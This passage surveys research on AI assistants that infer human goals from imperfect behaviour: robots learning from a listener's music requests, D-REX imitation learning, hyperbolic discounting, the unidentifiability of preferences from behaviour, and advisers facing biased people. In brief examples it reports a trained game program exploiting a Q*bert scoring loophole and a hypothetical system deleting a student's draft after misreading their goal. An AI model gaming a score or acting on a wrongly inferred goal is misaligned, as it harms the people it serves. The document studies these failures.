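The limit is finite because the chance that folk leads the count of requests shrinks exponentially. That chance is at most 13% after 100 songs and 2% after 200. Adding these chances over all rounds shows that the robot plays at most about 50 folk songs on average. The actual average is only 12 if the robot breaks ties with a coin flip, for an average loss of 2.4.

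If the person instead requests folk 60% of the time, they lose 0.12 per song without the robot. The robot soon plays only folk, which raises the loss to 0.2 per song. As before, it removes the person's inconsistency, but this time they heard jazz only because they were inconsistent.

### Why the same rule fails with a learner

A *greedy* learner always requests the genre with the best average so far. Suppose they know from long experience that they enjoy half of all folk songs, but have never heard jazz. They request jazz first, and there is a 30% chance that they dislike the song. If they do, their average for jazz is 0, so they request folk next. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of the latest request, it plays folk. Hearing more folk doesn't change this person's estimate of it, so they keep requesting it and the robot keeps playing it for ever, at an average loss of 0.2 per song compared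 with jazz.

According to Proposition 4, copying the most frequent request can fail in this way when one option's value is known and the other's isn't. The robot's mistake is to treat the requests as independent. A thousand requests for folk may all follow from one disappointing jazz song, so they are weaker evidence than a thousand independent requests would be.

Proposition 2 describes a robot that avoids the trap by making the person explore. It sets aside some rounds for each option and chooses that option whatever the person requests. These rounds become rarer but never stop. For example, the robot could alternate between jazz and folk in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which uses 100 of the first 10,000 rounds. In all other rounds, it plays the most requested genre.

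The forced jazz songs move the person's average for jazz towards 70%, and they start to request jazz. Once these requests outnumber the earlier ones for folk, the robot switches too. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round falls to zero if the person most often requests the option with the best average so far. The proposition doesn't cover how long this takes, and a long history of folk requests could delay the switch considerably.

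This robot removes scoring loss without ever being told which genre is better. The true values affect what the person enjoys, and therefore what they request next, so the requests that follow the robot's forced songs give it new evidence about those values. A robot couldn't remove the loss this way in the earlier example of two worlds, because the person's picks there didn't depend on the true values.

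### Requests that reveal every reward

Some people who choose badly on their own are very easy to help. Suppose a person follows *win-stay-lose-shift*, requesting the same genre again if they enjoyed the last song and switching if they didn't. The only genres are jazz and folk, and the person enjoys 70% of jazz songs and 50% of folk songs. Unaided, they never settle on jazz, however many songs they hear. They hear folk 37.5% of the time, so over 1,000 songs they enjoy about 75 fewer than if they had always chosen jazz.

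A robot that knows the person's rule can work out every reward from their requests. If it plays jazz, a request for jazz next means the person enjoyed the song, and a request for folk means they didn't. The robot then has the same information as a player who sees the rewards directly, so it can use the best known strategy for an ordinary bandit. By Proposition 5, the pair can match the lowest regret possible in that problem, at least when every reward is 0 or 1.

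The person's requests can inform the robot even when they make no sense as choices. Chan and colleagues also consider a person who requests option 1 after any success and option 0 after any failure, regardless of which option produced the result. The robot can again work out every reward, so the pair can again do as well as possible.

However, the robot learns from the reward as the person registers it. Take the earlier user who mostly gets results backwards, so that success rates of 80% and 50% look like 34% and 55%. Acting alone and following win-stay-lose-shift, this user takes the worse option about 59% of the time and loses 0.18 per round. A robot that treats their requests as accurate reports will eventually take the worse option almost every time and lose 0.3 per round.

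Proposition 6 gives a limit that applies to any robot. It uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much the requests reduce uncertainty about which option is best. If *N* options are equally likely to be best at the start, and the robot's chance of pulling a wrong one at time *t* is at most *f*, then

$$I(j^*; h_1, \ldots, h_t) \ge (1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

The left side is the information that the requests *h* up to time *t* carry about the best option, *j*\*. If there are 16 options and the requests carry one bit, the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 4(1 − *f*) − 1, so *f* is at least one half for any robot, however it processes the requests. With only two options, the right side is never above zero, so the inequality puts no limit on *f* in the choice between jazz and folk.

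The information in the person's behaviour limits how well the person and the robot can do together, and it can be worth far more than the person's choices themselves. The person's requests can't contain more information about the best option than their own experience does. A robot that always chooses its current best guess may leave the person with too little experience to inform it, and Chan and colleagues point out that such a robot can't achieve the best possible rate of learning.

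### Experiments with simulated and real people

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. They drew each option's chance of success at random between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to act as the robot for each of several kinds of simulated person. Training used the simulated rewards, but the trained robot's only inputs were the requests and its own past actions.

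The table gives the change in total reward over the 50 rounds, compared with the same simulated person acting without help. In the last column, the robot had trained with a person who already knew the best option but occasionally made mistakes.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot trained for this person | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random requests (ε-greedy) | +2.13 | −3.95 |
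| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Requests each option as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some noise (upper-credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal calculation (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right model, the win-stay-lose-shift pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. This figure and the table imply that the person's regret was about 7.3 unaided and 9.2 with the wrong model. (Chan and colleagues describe the last figure as double the 3.5, which would be about 7.) The robot for the Gittins strategy could have avoided any loss by copying every request, so its −0.71 reflects imperfect training.

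The wrong model did harm in four of the five cases. The exception was the upper-credible-limit strategy, which researchers have used to describe how people behave in bandit problems. If real people use a similar strategy, treating them as already knowing their preferences may do less damage than it did in the other four cases.

Training a robot for the wrong kind of learning was also risky. The ε-greedy person gained only from the robot trained for them, and the other five made their results worse. The ε-greedy robot, however, helped all four of the strategies that had clear room for improvement.

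Pairs tended to do better when the person's early requests carried more information. Across the strategies and some variants of them, the correlation between the information in the first five requests and the pair's regret was −0.82. The assistant could generally help more when the person's strategy was less random. Thompson sampling deliberately randomises, which makes each request harder to interpret, and it gained the least of the four strategies that improved.

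In another version, the robot decided in each round whether to pull an option itself or let the person do so. It learned to work in three stages. It first pulled options evenly so that the person could learn about them, then let the person choose and watched, and finally pulled the option it estimated to be best. When the person already knew the values, the robot skipped the first stage.

All of this evidence comes from simulations of simple strategies. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied 52 people who received a different kind of assistance. Each person played six slot machines for 30 rounds. In each round, they named a machine, saw an algorithm's suggestion, and then made the final choice. Unlike Chan and colleagues' robot, the algorithms could use the rewards.

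Unaided people had an average regret of 23. Two of the algorithms scored 23 and 22 when they played alone, but only the second improved people's results, and people did about 6 points better with it than with the first. People switched from their own choice to the suggestion only about 4% of the time, roughly once per game. Pandya and colleagues found that the suggestions mainly affected what people chose in later rounds. A robot that overrides requests can directly make a person explore, while an adviser has to rely on this slower influence.

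### What an observer can learn from a learner

An observer who only watches can still do about as well as the learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always copies the learner's previous action has regret at most 1 higher than the learner's. The observer repeats the learner's mistakes, but these become rarer as the learner improves. The paper leaves open how much more an observer could gain by acting through the person, as Chan and colleagues' robot does.

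Learning can also make behaviour more informative. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two buttons that deliver an apple or a banana. Suppose the fruit is random whichever button is pressed. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who doesn't know it tends to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other. An observer who sees the fruit can infer the learner's preference from these choices, even though they don't help the learner get the preferred fruit.

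The observer has to allow for the fact that the person is learning. In a small grid world with 25 possible goals, Giles and Chan's observer initially gave each goal a 4% probability. When it assumed the learner's behaviour was fixed, the true goal's probability was still barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. When it allowed for learning but had the details wrong, the true goal usually ended up with a much higher probability. This is more encouraging than Chan and colleagues' results with mismatched robots, but Giles and Chan varied only one setting within a single family of learning rules, while Chan and colleagues swapped whole strategies.

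An assistant that sees only a person's choices can learn much more slowly than one that sees how much the person enjoyed each option. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers a recommender system whose user accepts any suggestion unless experience shows that another option is clearly better. The system sees only acceptances and rejections. To identify the best option with an error probability of at most δ, it needs a number of recommendations proportional to 1/δ. A system that sees the user's enjoyment needs a number proportional to log(1/δ). Reducing the error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many recommendations for the system that sees only choices, but only twice as many for the system that sees enjoyment.

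The difference arises because an inexperienced user may reject the best option after a run of bad luck. In the basic version of the model, the chance of this falls only in proportion to the number of recommendations the user has accepted. Yao and colleagues' system therefore first builds up the user's experience by repeating each option until the user rejects it, and only later treats a rejection as a reason to drop an option for good. This delay is unnecessary with the win-stay-lose-shift listener, because each request reveals the previous reward.

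An assistant's recommendations can also make users' choices uninformative. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) studies a recommender whose users know things it doesn't. If it always recommends a choice, users start to follow it blindly before it has finished learning. Their choices then no longer reflect what they know, and learning stalls. Komiyama and Noda find that the recommender learns much faster, and users do better, if it makes no recommendation when it expects several options to be about equally good.

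### Teaching at a short-term cost

Chan and colleagues' robot makes the final choice, but in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) the person makes it, and an algorithm selects which information the person sees. The algorithm has the correct weight for each piece of information, so the evidence that corrects the person doesn't have to come from the person's own choices.

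In their example, a doctor predicts a patient's risk from up to three tests. The correct weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The test results are independent and on a common scale, so the expected squared error is

$$\text{error} = \sum_{\text{not shown}} a_i^2 + \sum_{\text{shown}} (a_i - h_i)^2$$

where *aᵢ* is the correct weight and *hᵢ* is the doctor's. Showing all three tests gives an error of 0.2525. Showing only tests 2 and 3 gives 0.0925, because the doctor overrates test 1 so badly that it does more harm than good.

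Now suppose the doctor learns a test's correct weight after using it once. If the algorithm shows all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and 0 for every later patient. If it always withholds test 1, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later patient. The total error from withholding the test is 0.1825 after two patients, which is less than the 0.2525 from showing all three, but it rises to 0.2725 after three patients.

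Which policy is better depends on how much the designer cares about later patients. Noti and colleagues represent this with a patience parameter, δ, so that each patient's error counts δ times as much as the previous patient's. The parameter can also represent the probability that there will be another patient. In the example, showing test 1 is worthwhile when δ is above 0.64. Noti and colleagues prove that some fixed set of tests is always optimal, so the algorithm never needs to teach first and then switch to other tests. As δ rises, the best set becomes more informative, even if the doctor initially misreads it.

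That result requires the tests to be independent. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) shows that when tests are correlated, always using the same set can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose a doctor always sees a chest X-ray and blood cultures but never the patient's oxygen level. The doctor can estimate the oxygen level from the other results but has never learned how much weight to give it, so even a good estimate can lead to a bad diagnosis. The best policy is to vary the tests at first, much like the exploring stage that Chan and colleagues' robot learned, and then settle on one set.

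Guan and colleagues calculate how strongly two equally important tests must be correlated before the algorithm should alternate between them. Suppose the doctor initially gives both tests no weight, can see only one per patient, and halves the error in a test's weight each time they see it. The algorithm should then alternate if the correlation is above about 0.36 when δ is 0.9, or above about 0.12 when δ is 0.99.

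Both models assume that people learn from every test they see, whatever help they get. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites studies in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but reduced their mental engagement. If help slows learning, teaching takes longer to become worthwhile. In Noti and colleagues' model, the algorithm should then more readily choose less informative tests that the doctor already understands.

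## Inferring the goal behind poor or biased behaviour

Someone learning to fly a simulated lunar lander may crash it repeatedly, and a system that imitates them will learn to crash. A system that uses reward inference instead estimates that the person is trying to land and looks for a better way to do it. This can work well if the person has the right goal but pursues it badly. It is much harder if the person errs in the same direction every time, because a consistent error is hard to distinguish from a preference.

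### Making a demonstrator worse to learn what they want

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, present a method for the first case called D-REX. It starts from a few recordings of someone doing a task, known as demonstrations, and nobody has to rate them. The method has five steps:

1. *Clone.* Train a neural network to predict what the demonstrator does in each situation.
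2. *Add noise.* Run this clone many times, replacing a share ε of its actions with random ones. In video games, the researchers used five noise levels between 2% and 100%, with 20 runs at each.
3. *Rank.* Assume that runs with less noise are better.
4. *Learn a reward.* Train a second network to assign a reward to each situation, so that better-ranked runs have higher totals.
5. *Optimise.* Use reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that earns the most learned reward.

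Suppose a clone of a beginner's driving covers 300 metres a minute in a simulated car. With half its actions random it covers 150 metres, and with all of them random it hardly moves. The second network can reproduce this ranking by giving more reward for more distance. Reinforcement learning might then find a way to cover 600 metres a minute, which nobody demonstrated. This is an improvement only if more distance is still better beyond the range of the data. If driving faster than 400 metres a minute were dangerous, the ranked runs would not show it.

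The ranking is right only if the demonstrator does better than chance. Suppose the clone takes the best action with probability *b* without noise, and there are many possible actions. At noise level ε, it then fails to take the best action with probability 1 − *b*(1 − ε). With *b* = 0.6, this probability rises from 40% without noise to 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1.

In the earlier example with four options, the person who overrates D averages 5.0, while random picks average 6. More noise therefore improves results, so the method's ranking is backwards. The method would learn that D is the most valuable option, because D becomes rarer as noise increases. With the original scores, the person averages 7.35, so the ranking is correct. But B is then the option that becomes rarer with noise, so the method would choose B and get 8, and the scoring loss of 2 would remain.

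The beginner's car can improve much more because the learned reward is for distance, not for particular steering movements. The beginner already knows that going further is better but couldn't search for the movements that achieve it. Reinforcement learning does that search.

Rankings also help to narrow down the reward because they show how the alternatives compare with each other, whereas a demonstration of the best behaviour shows only that it is the best. Under simplifying assumptions, Brown and colleagues show that each correct comparison between two randomly chosen runs eliminates half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would eliminate about 99% of them. The comparisons in D-REX are neither fully random nor always correct, so the result explains why rankings are useful but doesn't guarantee that D-REX finds the right reward.

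### When the theorem guarantees an improvement

Brown and colleagues' Theorem 1 states when the learned behaviour is certain to beat the demonstrator:

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here *J\** is the total true reward of the best possible behaviour and *J_D* is the demonstrator's average total. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as speed, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in this reward for any situation. The *feature gap*, ε_Φ, is the largest difference between the best behaviour and the learned behaviour in any one feature's discounted total.

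With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 and a feature gap of 0.3, the right side is 0.3 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.5, so the demonstrator must fall short of the optimum by more than 0.5. If the shortfall is 0.8, the learned behaviour outperforms the demonstrator by at least 0.3.

The proof limits how far the learned behaviour can fall below the best. Differences in the features can account for at most 0.3 of the gap, because the weights add up to no more than 1. The reward error can make the best behaviour look worse by up to 0.01 per step and the learned behaviour look better by the same amount. Together these errors come to 0.02 per step, which adds up to 0.2 with a discount factor of 0.9. The learned behaviour is therefore at most 0.5 below the best, so it outperforms any demonstrator who is more than 0.5 below.

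The guarantee weakens quickly in longer tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same errors raise the threshold to 2.3. The guarantee is also useless when the learned reward is badly wrong. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no behaviour can earn more than 10 in total. An error of 0.5 in the reward for a single situation puts the threshold above 10, so the theorem could not guarantee an improvement over even the worst demonstrator.

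The theorem applies no matter how the reward was learned, and it doesn't show that ranking by noise makes the error small. A developer can't check the condition from demonstrations alone, because both sides of it depend on the true reward.

### Results with simulated robots and games

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and seven Atari games. It learned from one demonstration for each robot and ten for each game, all produced by partly trained programs. The last column shows the game results when the researchers replaced the learned reward with one point for every moment the program stayed in play.

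| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Reward for staying in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
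| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, a program rewarded only for staying in play also beat it, using no information from the demonstrator. Some of D-REX's improvement in those games may therefore have come from long practice with a reward that suits many games. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence that D-REX learned something about the goal. In both, a program can stay in play indefinitely by doing nothing, and the reward for staying in play produced scores of 0 and 1.

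The researchers trained D-REX three times on each task and reported the run with the highest true score. A developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the best run this way. For the games, they also added recordings in which the program did nothing and ranked them worst. Without these recordings, the trained program sometimes sat on the start screen collecting small rewards. Adding them gave the system some human knowledge about the goal that was not in the demonstrations.

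The Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. It counts as a success if V is the game's score, but a designer who wanted the program to play properly might disagree.

### Two newer ways to pass the demonstrator

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, assume that people often aim for an acceptable result, not the best one. Their method doesn't estimate a reward. A designer lists several costs, such as how far from the landing pad a lunar lander comes down and how fast it is spinning. The system then tries to do better than the demonstration on every cost by some margin. The penalty for each cost is

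$$\max\{0,\ \alpha\,(f-f_D)+1\}$$

where *f* is the system's cost, *f_D* is the demonstrator's and α sets the margin. If α = 2 and the demonstrator lands 3 metres off target, landing 2.8 metres off gives a penalty of 0.6, and landing 2.5 metres off gives none.

If all the penalties are zero, the demonstrator would find the result acceptable however they weigh the costs, as long as they never prefer a higher cost. Somebody has to choose the costs and know which direction is better, as with the cues in Dawes's equal weighting. If wasting fuel matters but is not on the list, a system could satisfy the guarantee while wasting more fuel than the demonstrator did. The guarantee also covers only what the demonstrator would accept. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues report that, in tests with human and synthetic demonstrations, their method had much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than existing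 methods and competitive true rewards.

In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), the learner receives the true reward for its own actions and a record of the situations an expert passed through, from which it infers the expert's actions. It shifts between following the expert and relying on its own experience, depending on which seems more useful. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learner with no expert to learn from, so this figure doesn't measure how far it surpassed the expert.

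According to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, an imitator cannot improve on its expert without a true reward or some other correcting signal. D-REX has no true reward, but its assumption that noise makes behaviour worse serves as a correcting signal. That assumption is reasonable for a clumsy driver, whose actions are usually better than random ones. But it doesn't help detect that a competent driver is heading for the wrong place.

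### A diner who gives in to temptation

Some errors are regular enough to model. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. With *k* = 1, tomorrow's $110 counts as $55, less than $100 today. At 30 and 31 days, the two amounts count as about $3.23 and $3.44, so waiting the extra day looks worthwhile. On day 30, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

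In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) build this bias into a model that infers preferences. They distinguish *naive* planners, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, from *sophisticated* planners, who do. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Beth has similar tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route to the café.

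Alice's route makes little sense if she plans consistently. She could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop if she preferred doughnuts, or kept walking if she preferred the café. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her and a café meal 10. The two doughnut shops are six and seven steps away, the café is nine, and *k* = 1 per step. At the start, the nearer doughnut counts as 6/7 ≈ 0.86 and the café meal as 10/10 = 1, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 6, and the café meal, still two steps away, counts as 10/3 ≈ 3.3.

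She would behave this way if the meal were worth between about 8.6 and 18. If it were worth less, she would not have walked past the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have kept walking. Her lapse is therefore evidence that she prefers the café, but not overwhelmingly.

Evans and colleagues then considered three outings in which one person ate doughnuts twice and took the longer route to the café once. A model without the bias treats the café visit as noise and infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The model that includes the bias gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

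Using the invented values above, the person's three meals are worth 7.3 on average. An assistant that always brought doughnuts would provide 6, and one that always brought the café meal would provide 10. The value of assistance would therefore be −1.3 with the first model and 2.7 with the second. However, with a probability of 59%, there is still a 41% chance that the second assistant is the mistaken one.

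Evans and colleagues also compared the model with people's judgements. Of 50 participants who saw the same three outings, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is consistent with an even split. In another experiment, 120 participants rated temptation as the best explanation for routes like Alice's and Beth's, but they had already seen outings that suggested a preference for the café. Participants without this background more often offered explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences. For instance, Alice might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open.

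The model's inference depends on including hyperbolic discounting among the possible biases and on treating the undiscounted values as what the person really wants. Alice might agree with the second assumption on her way to the café but change her mind when she reaches the doughnut shop.

Knowing that somebody discounts this way is not always enough to work out what would be best for them. Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about such a person's reward to identify the optimal policy. For example, if Alice had gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, the café meal could have been worth 5 or 8 to her, and an assistant should take her to the café only if the meal is worth 8.

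### Why simple explanations don't solve the problem

Evans and colleagues' model includes only a few kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a system could infer if it considered every possible explanation and preferred the simple ones.

We can describe a person by a reward, *R*, and a *planner*, *p*, which turns any reward into behaviour. The pair fits the observed behaviour, π, if *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward can fit, because we can choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Unlike some other ambiguities in reward inference, this one may remain however many tasks the system observes.

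Scientists often reject contrived explanations by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, three contrived explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
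- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and fails every time.

Any program that produces a planner and reward fitting the person's behaviour can also produce that behaviour with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each of the three contrived explanations adds only a few lines to that description, so all three are close to the minimum length.

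Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite either. Suppose a program describes a person who wants money and is fairly good at getting it. Adding two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner, makes it describe a person who hates money and is equally bad at avoiding it, so the two programs have almost the same length.

These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but they would need to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that other measures, such as those that count a program's running time, do not solve the problem.

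They also conjecture, without proof, that sensible explanations are much more complex than the contrived ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify how strong each one is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and may change their minds. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the contrived explanations. Even if it is false, simplicity can't separate the sensible explanation from its opposite.

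Hedging can't remove the risk of a large loss if the assistant can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some possible reward function would be at least half the largest loss any behaviour could cause. If the largest possible loss is 10, every course of action risks a loss of at least 5.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision might help identify the goal behind it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player calls a bet. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. If the player were a computer program, someone could check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour. Doing the same for a human player would require knowing what the activity in her brain represents.

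People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. This supports Evans and colleagues' decision to compare their model with human judgements, although any mistakes in the shared assumptions would affect the comparison too.

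### Learning the bias from data

A system that assumes the wrong bias can infer a goal the person doesn't have. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. A system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

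To avoid choosing a bias in advance, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. They tested this with 12 simulated demonstrators moving around small maps. These included naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, with and without softmax noise. All the methods in the table used the same kind of network. Each figure is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner obtained when it pursued the goals the method had inferred.

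| How the system modelled the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67% |
| Assumed softmax noise | 80% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learned the planner and goals together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned the planner and goals together, with no such start | 3% |

The last method shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the demonstrator was optimal, this method correctly predicted the demonstrator's moves on altered maps 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. But the goals the last method inferred were almost worthless. Christiano's claim that better prediction does not by itself reveal what a person wants applies here too.

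The two successful methods both assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, but this alone can't rule out an explanation that reverses both the goal and the planning, so each method needed something more. One used 7,000 tasks with known goals, which provided evidence about value from outside the behaviour. The other assumed that demonstrators were close to optimal. If a person is far from optimal, starting from that assumption could point the system towards the wrong goal.

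Another weakness of the learned planner was that it was only approximate. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed nearly optimal behaviour. When demonstrators had a bias but no added noise, this planner obtained between 88% and 99% of the maximum reward, compared with 81% to 92% for the network that learned from known goals. The biases did little harm in these tasks because even a biased demonstrator usually reached the best location eventually, and knowing that location was enough to do well.

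Noise made a much larger difference. For a demonstrator with softmax noise and no other bias, the exact planner obtained 9% and the network 91%. Much of the benefit of learning the planner in this experiment therefore came from handling noise, so the results are weaker evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

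### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

A person's biases can help an observer who knows about them infer what that person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver behind slower traffic. A rational driver might merge and stay in lane whether or not they like going fast, because overtaking gains nothing in the long run. But a short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so an observer can tell which they prefer.

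Random mistakes can be informative too. If a person follows the softmax rule and the observer knows β, the frequency of the mistakes shows how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Perfect choices would show only which option the person prefers.

Chan, Critch and Dragan tested several biases by changing a rational planner's calculation. The planner values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it is likely to lead. Reducing the weight of future rewards makes the planner short-sighted, and exaggerating the probability of good outcomes makes it optimistic. The researchers created 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards each, and gave an observer the correct model of each simulated person.

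With enough data, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses helped, at some strengths, the observer identify the reward. After 30 actions, a certain degree of optimism was the most informative. Many biases made inference worse when they were extreme.

These benefits depend on knowing the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour. Suppose a diner values either the café or doughnuts one point more than the other, and an observer considers the two preferences equally likely. The diner really prefers the café but gives in to temptation and chooses doughnuts on two outings out of three. An observer who assumes softmax noise with β = 1 multiplies the odds that the diner prefers doughnuts by about 2.7 for each doughnut visit and divides them by the same number for each café visit.

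After three outings, this observer gives the café a probability of 27%, down from 50% before it had any data. After 30 outings with the same pattern, the probability is below 0.01%, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

However, even an inexact model of the bias can help. Chan, Critch and Dragan found evidence that an observer who knows the kind of bias but not its exact strength can still do better than one who assumes noise. Giles and Chan's observer benefited from allowing for learning even when it had the details wrong.

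These experiments used simulated people because testing real people would require knowing what they truly want. Researchers could ask them, but Chan, Critch and Dragan point out that biases may affect people's answers as well as their behaviour. If the researchers misjudged those biases, they would check the system against the wrong preferences.

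## Advising a person who judges the advice by a flawed score

An assistant that only gives advice can help only if the person's own score favors the advice. In the earlier example with four options, the person picks A, B, C and D 15, 60, 20 and 5% of the time and averages 7.35. Suppose an adviser knows the true values, and the person switches to a suggestion only if they score it higher than their own pick. If the adviser suggests A, the best option, only the 5% who would have picked D accept, and the average rises to 7.8. Suggesting B raises it to 8, because everyone who would have picked another option switches. An adviser that also knew each pick in advance could reach 8.4 by suggesting A to those about to pick D and B to those about to pick C. Under automation, an assistant that knew the true values would average 10 by always choosing A.

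An adviser may do better by suggesting an option that is not the best one. *When Suboptimal Rules* (2015) argues that advising systems should weigh the value of a piece of advice against the chance that the person accepts it.

The person's veto also doesn't protect against a mistake the adviser shares. If people overrate D at 10, none of them accept A, and suggesting B raises the average only from 5.0 to 5.2. If the adviser has copied their scores, it suggests D, everyone accepts, and the average falls to 1, as it did under automation.

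### Learning the goal and the bias together

De Peuter and Kaski designed an adviser for people facing a new problem, such as an architect with a new client. The adviser has to infer both what the person wants and how they err while it helps them. De Peuter and Kaski call this *AI-advised decision-making*.

Their model of the person has two stages. The person first thinks of an action, *a*, by the softmax rule with precision β₁. They then compare it with the suggestion, *a′*, and switch with probability

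$$P(a \to a') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta_2\,[\hat{Q}(a')-\hat{Q}(a)]\right)}$$

Here the flawed score is *Q̂*, the value the person expects from an action, including its later consequences, which they may misunderstand. Comparing two actions is easier than thinking of a good one, so β₂ can be larger than β₁. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 20, a person choosing unaided between two actions whose scores differ by 0.1 takes the higher-scoring one 55% of the time. If they have the lower-scoring action in mind and the adviser suggests the other, they switch 88% of the time. But if they wrongly score the suggestion 0.1 below the action they have in mind, they switch only 12% of the time.

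A person may reject a suggestion because they don't want it or because a bias got in the way. Suppose half of all visitors to a city like modern art, and half, independently, refuse to go more than 500 metres out of their way. If a museum is within the distance they will go, art lovers accept it 90% of the time and other visitors 10% of the time. When a visitor rejects a museum 800 metres away, the probability that they like modern art falls to 37%, and the probability that they avoid detours rises to 67%. If they then accept a similar museum nearby, the two probabilities rise to 84% and 85%. An adviser that ignored the detour habit would lower its estimate for modern art to 10% after the rejection and return it only to 50% after the acceptance. The inference works because the adviser considers only a few specified biases, which avoids the general problem of telling a bias from a goal.

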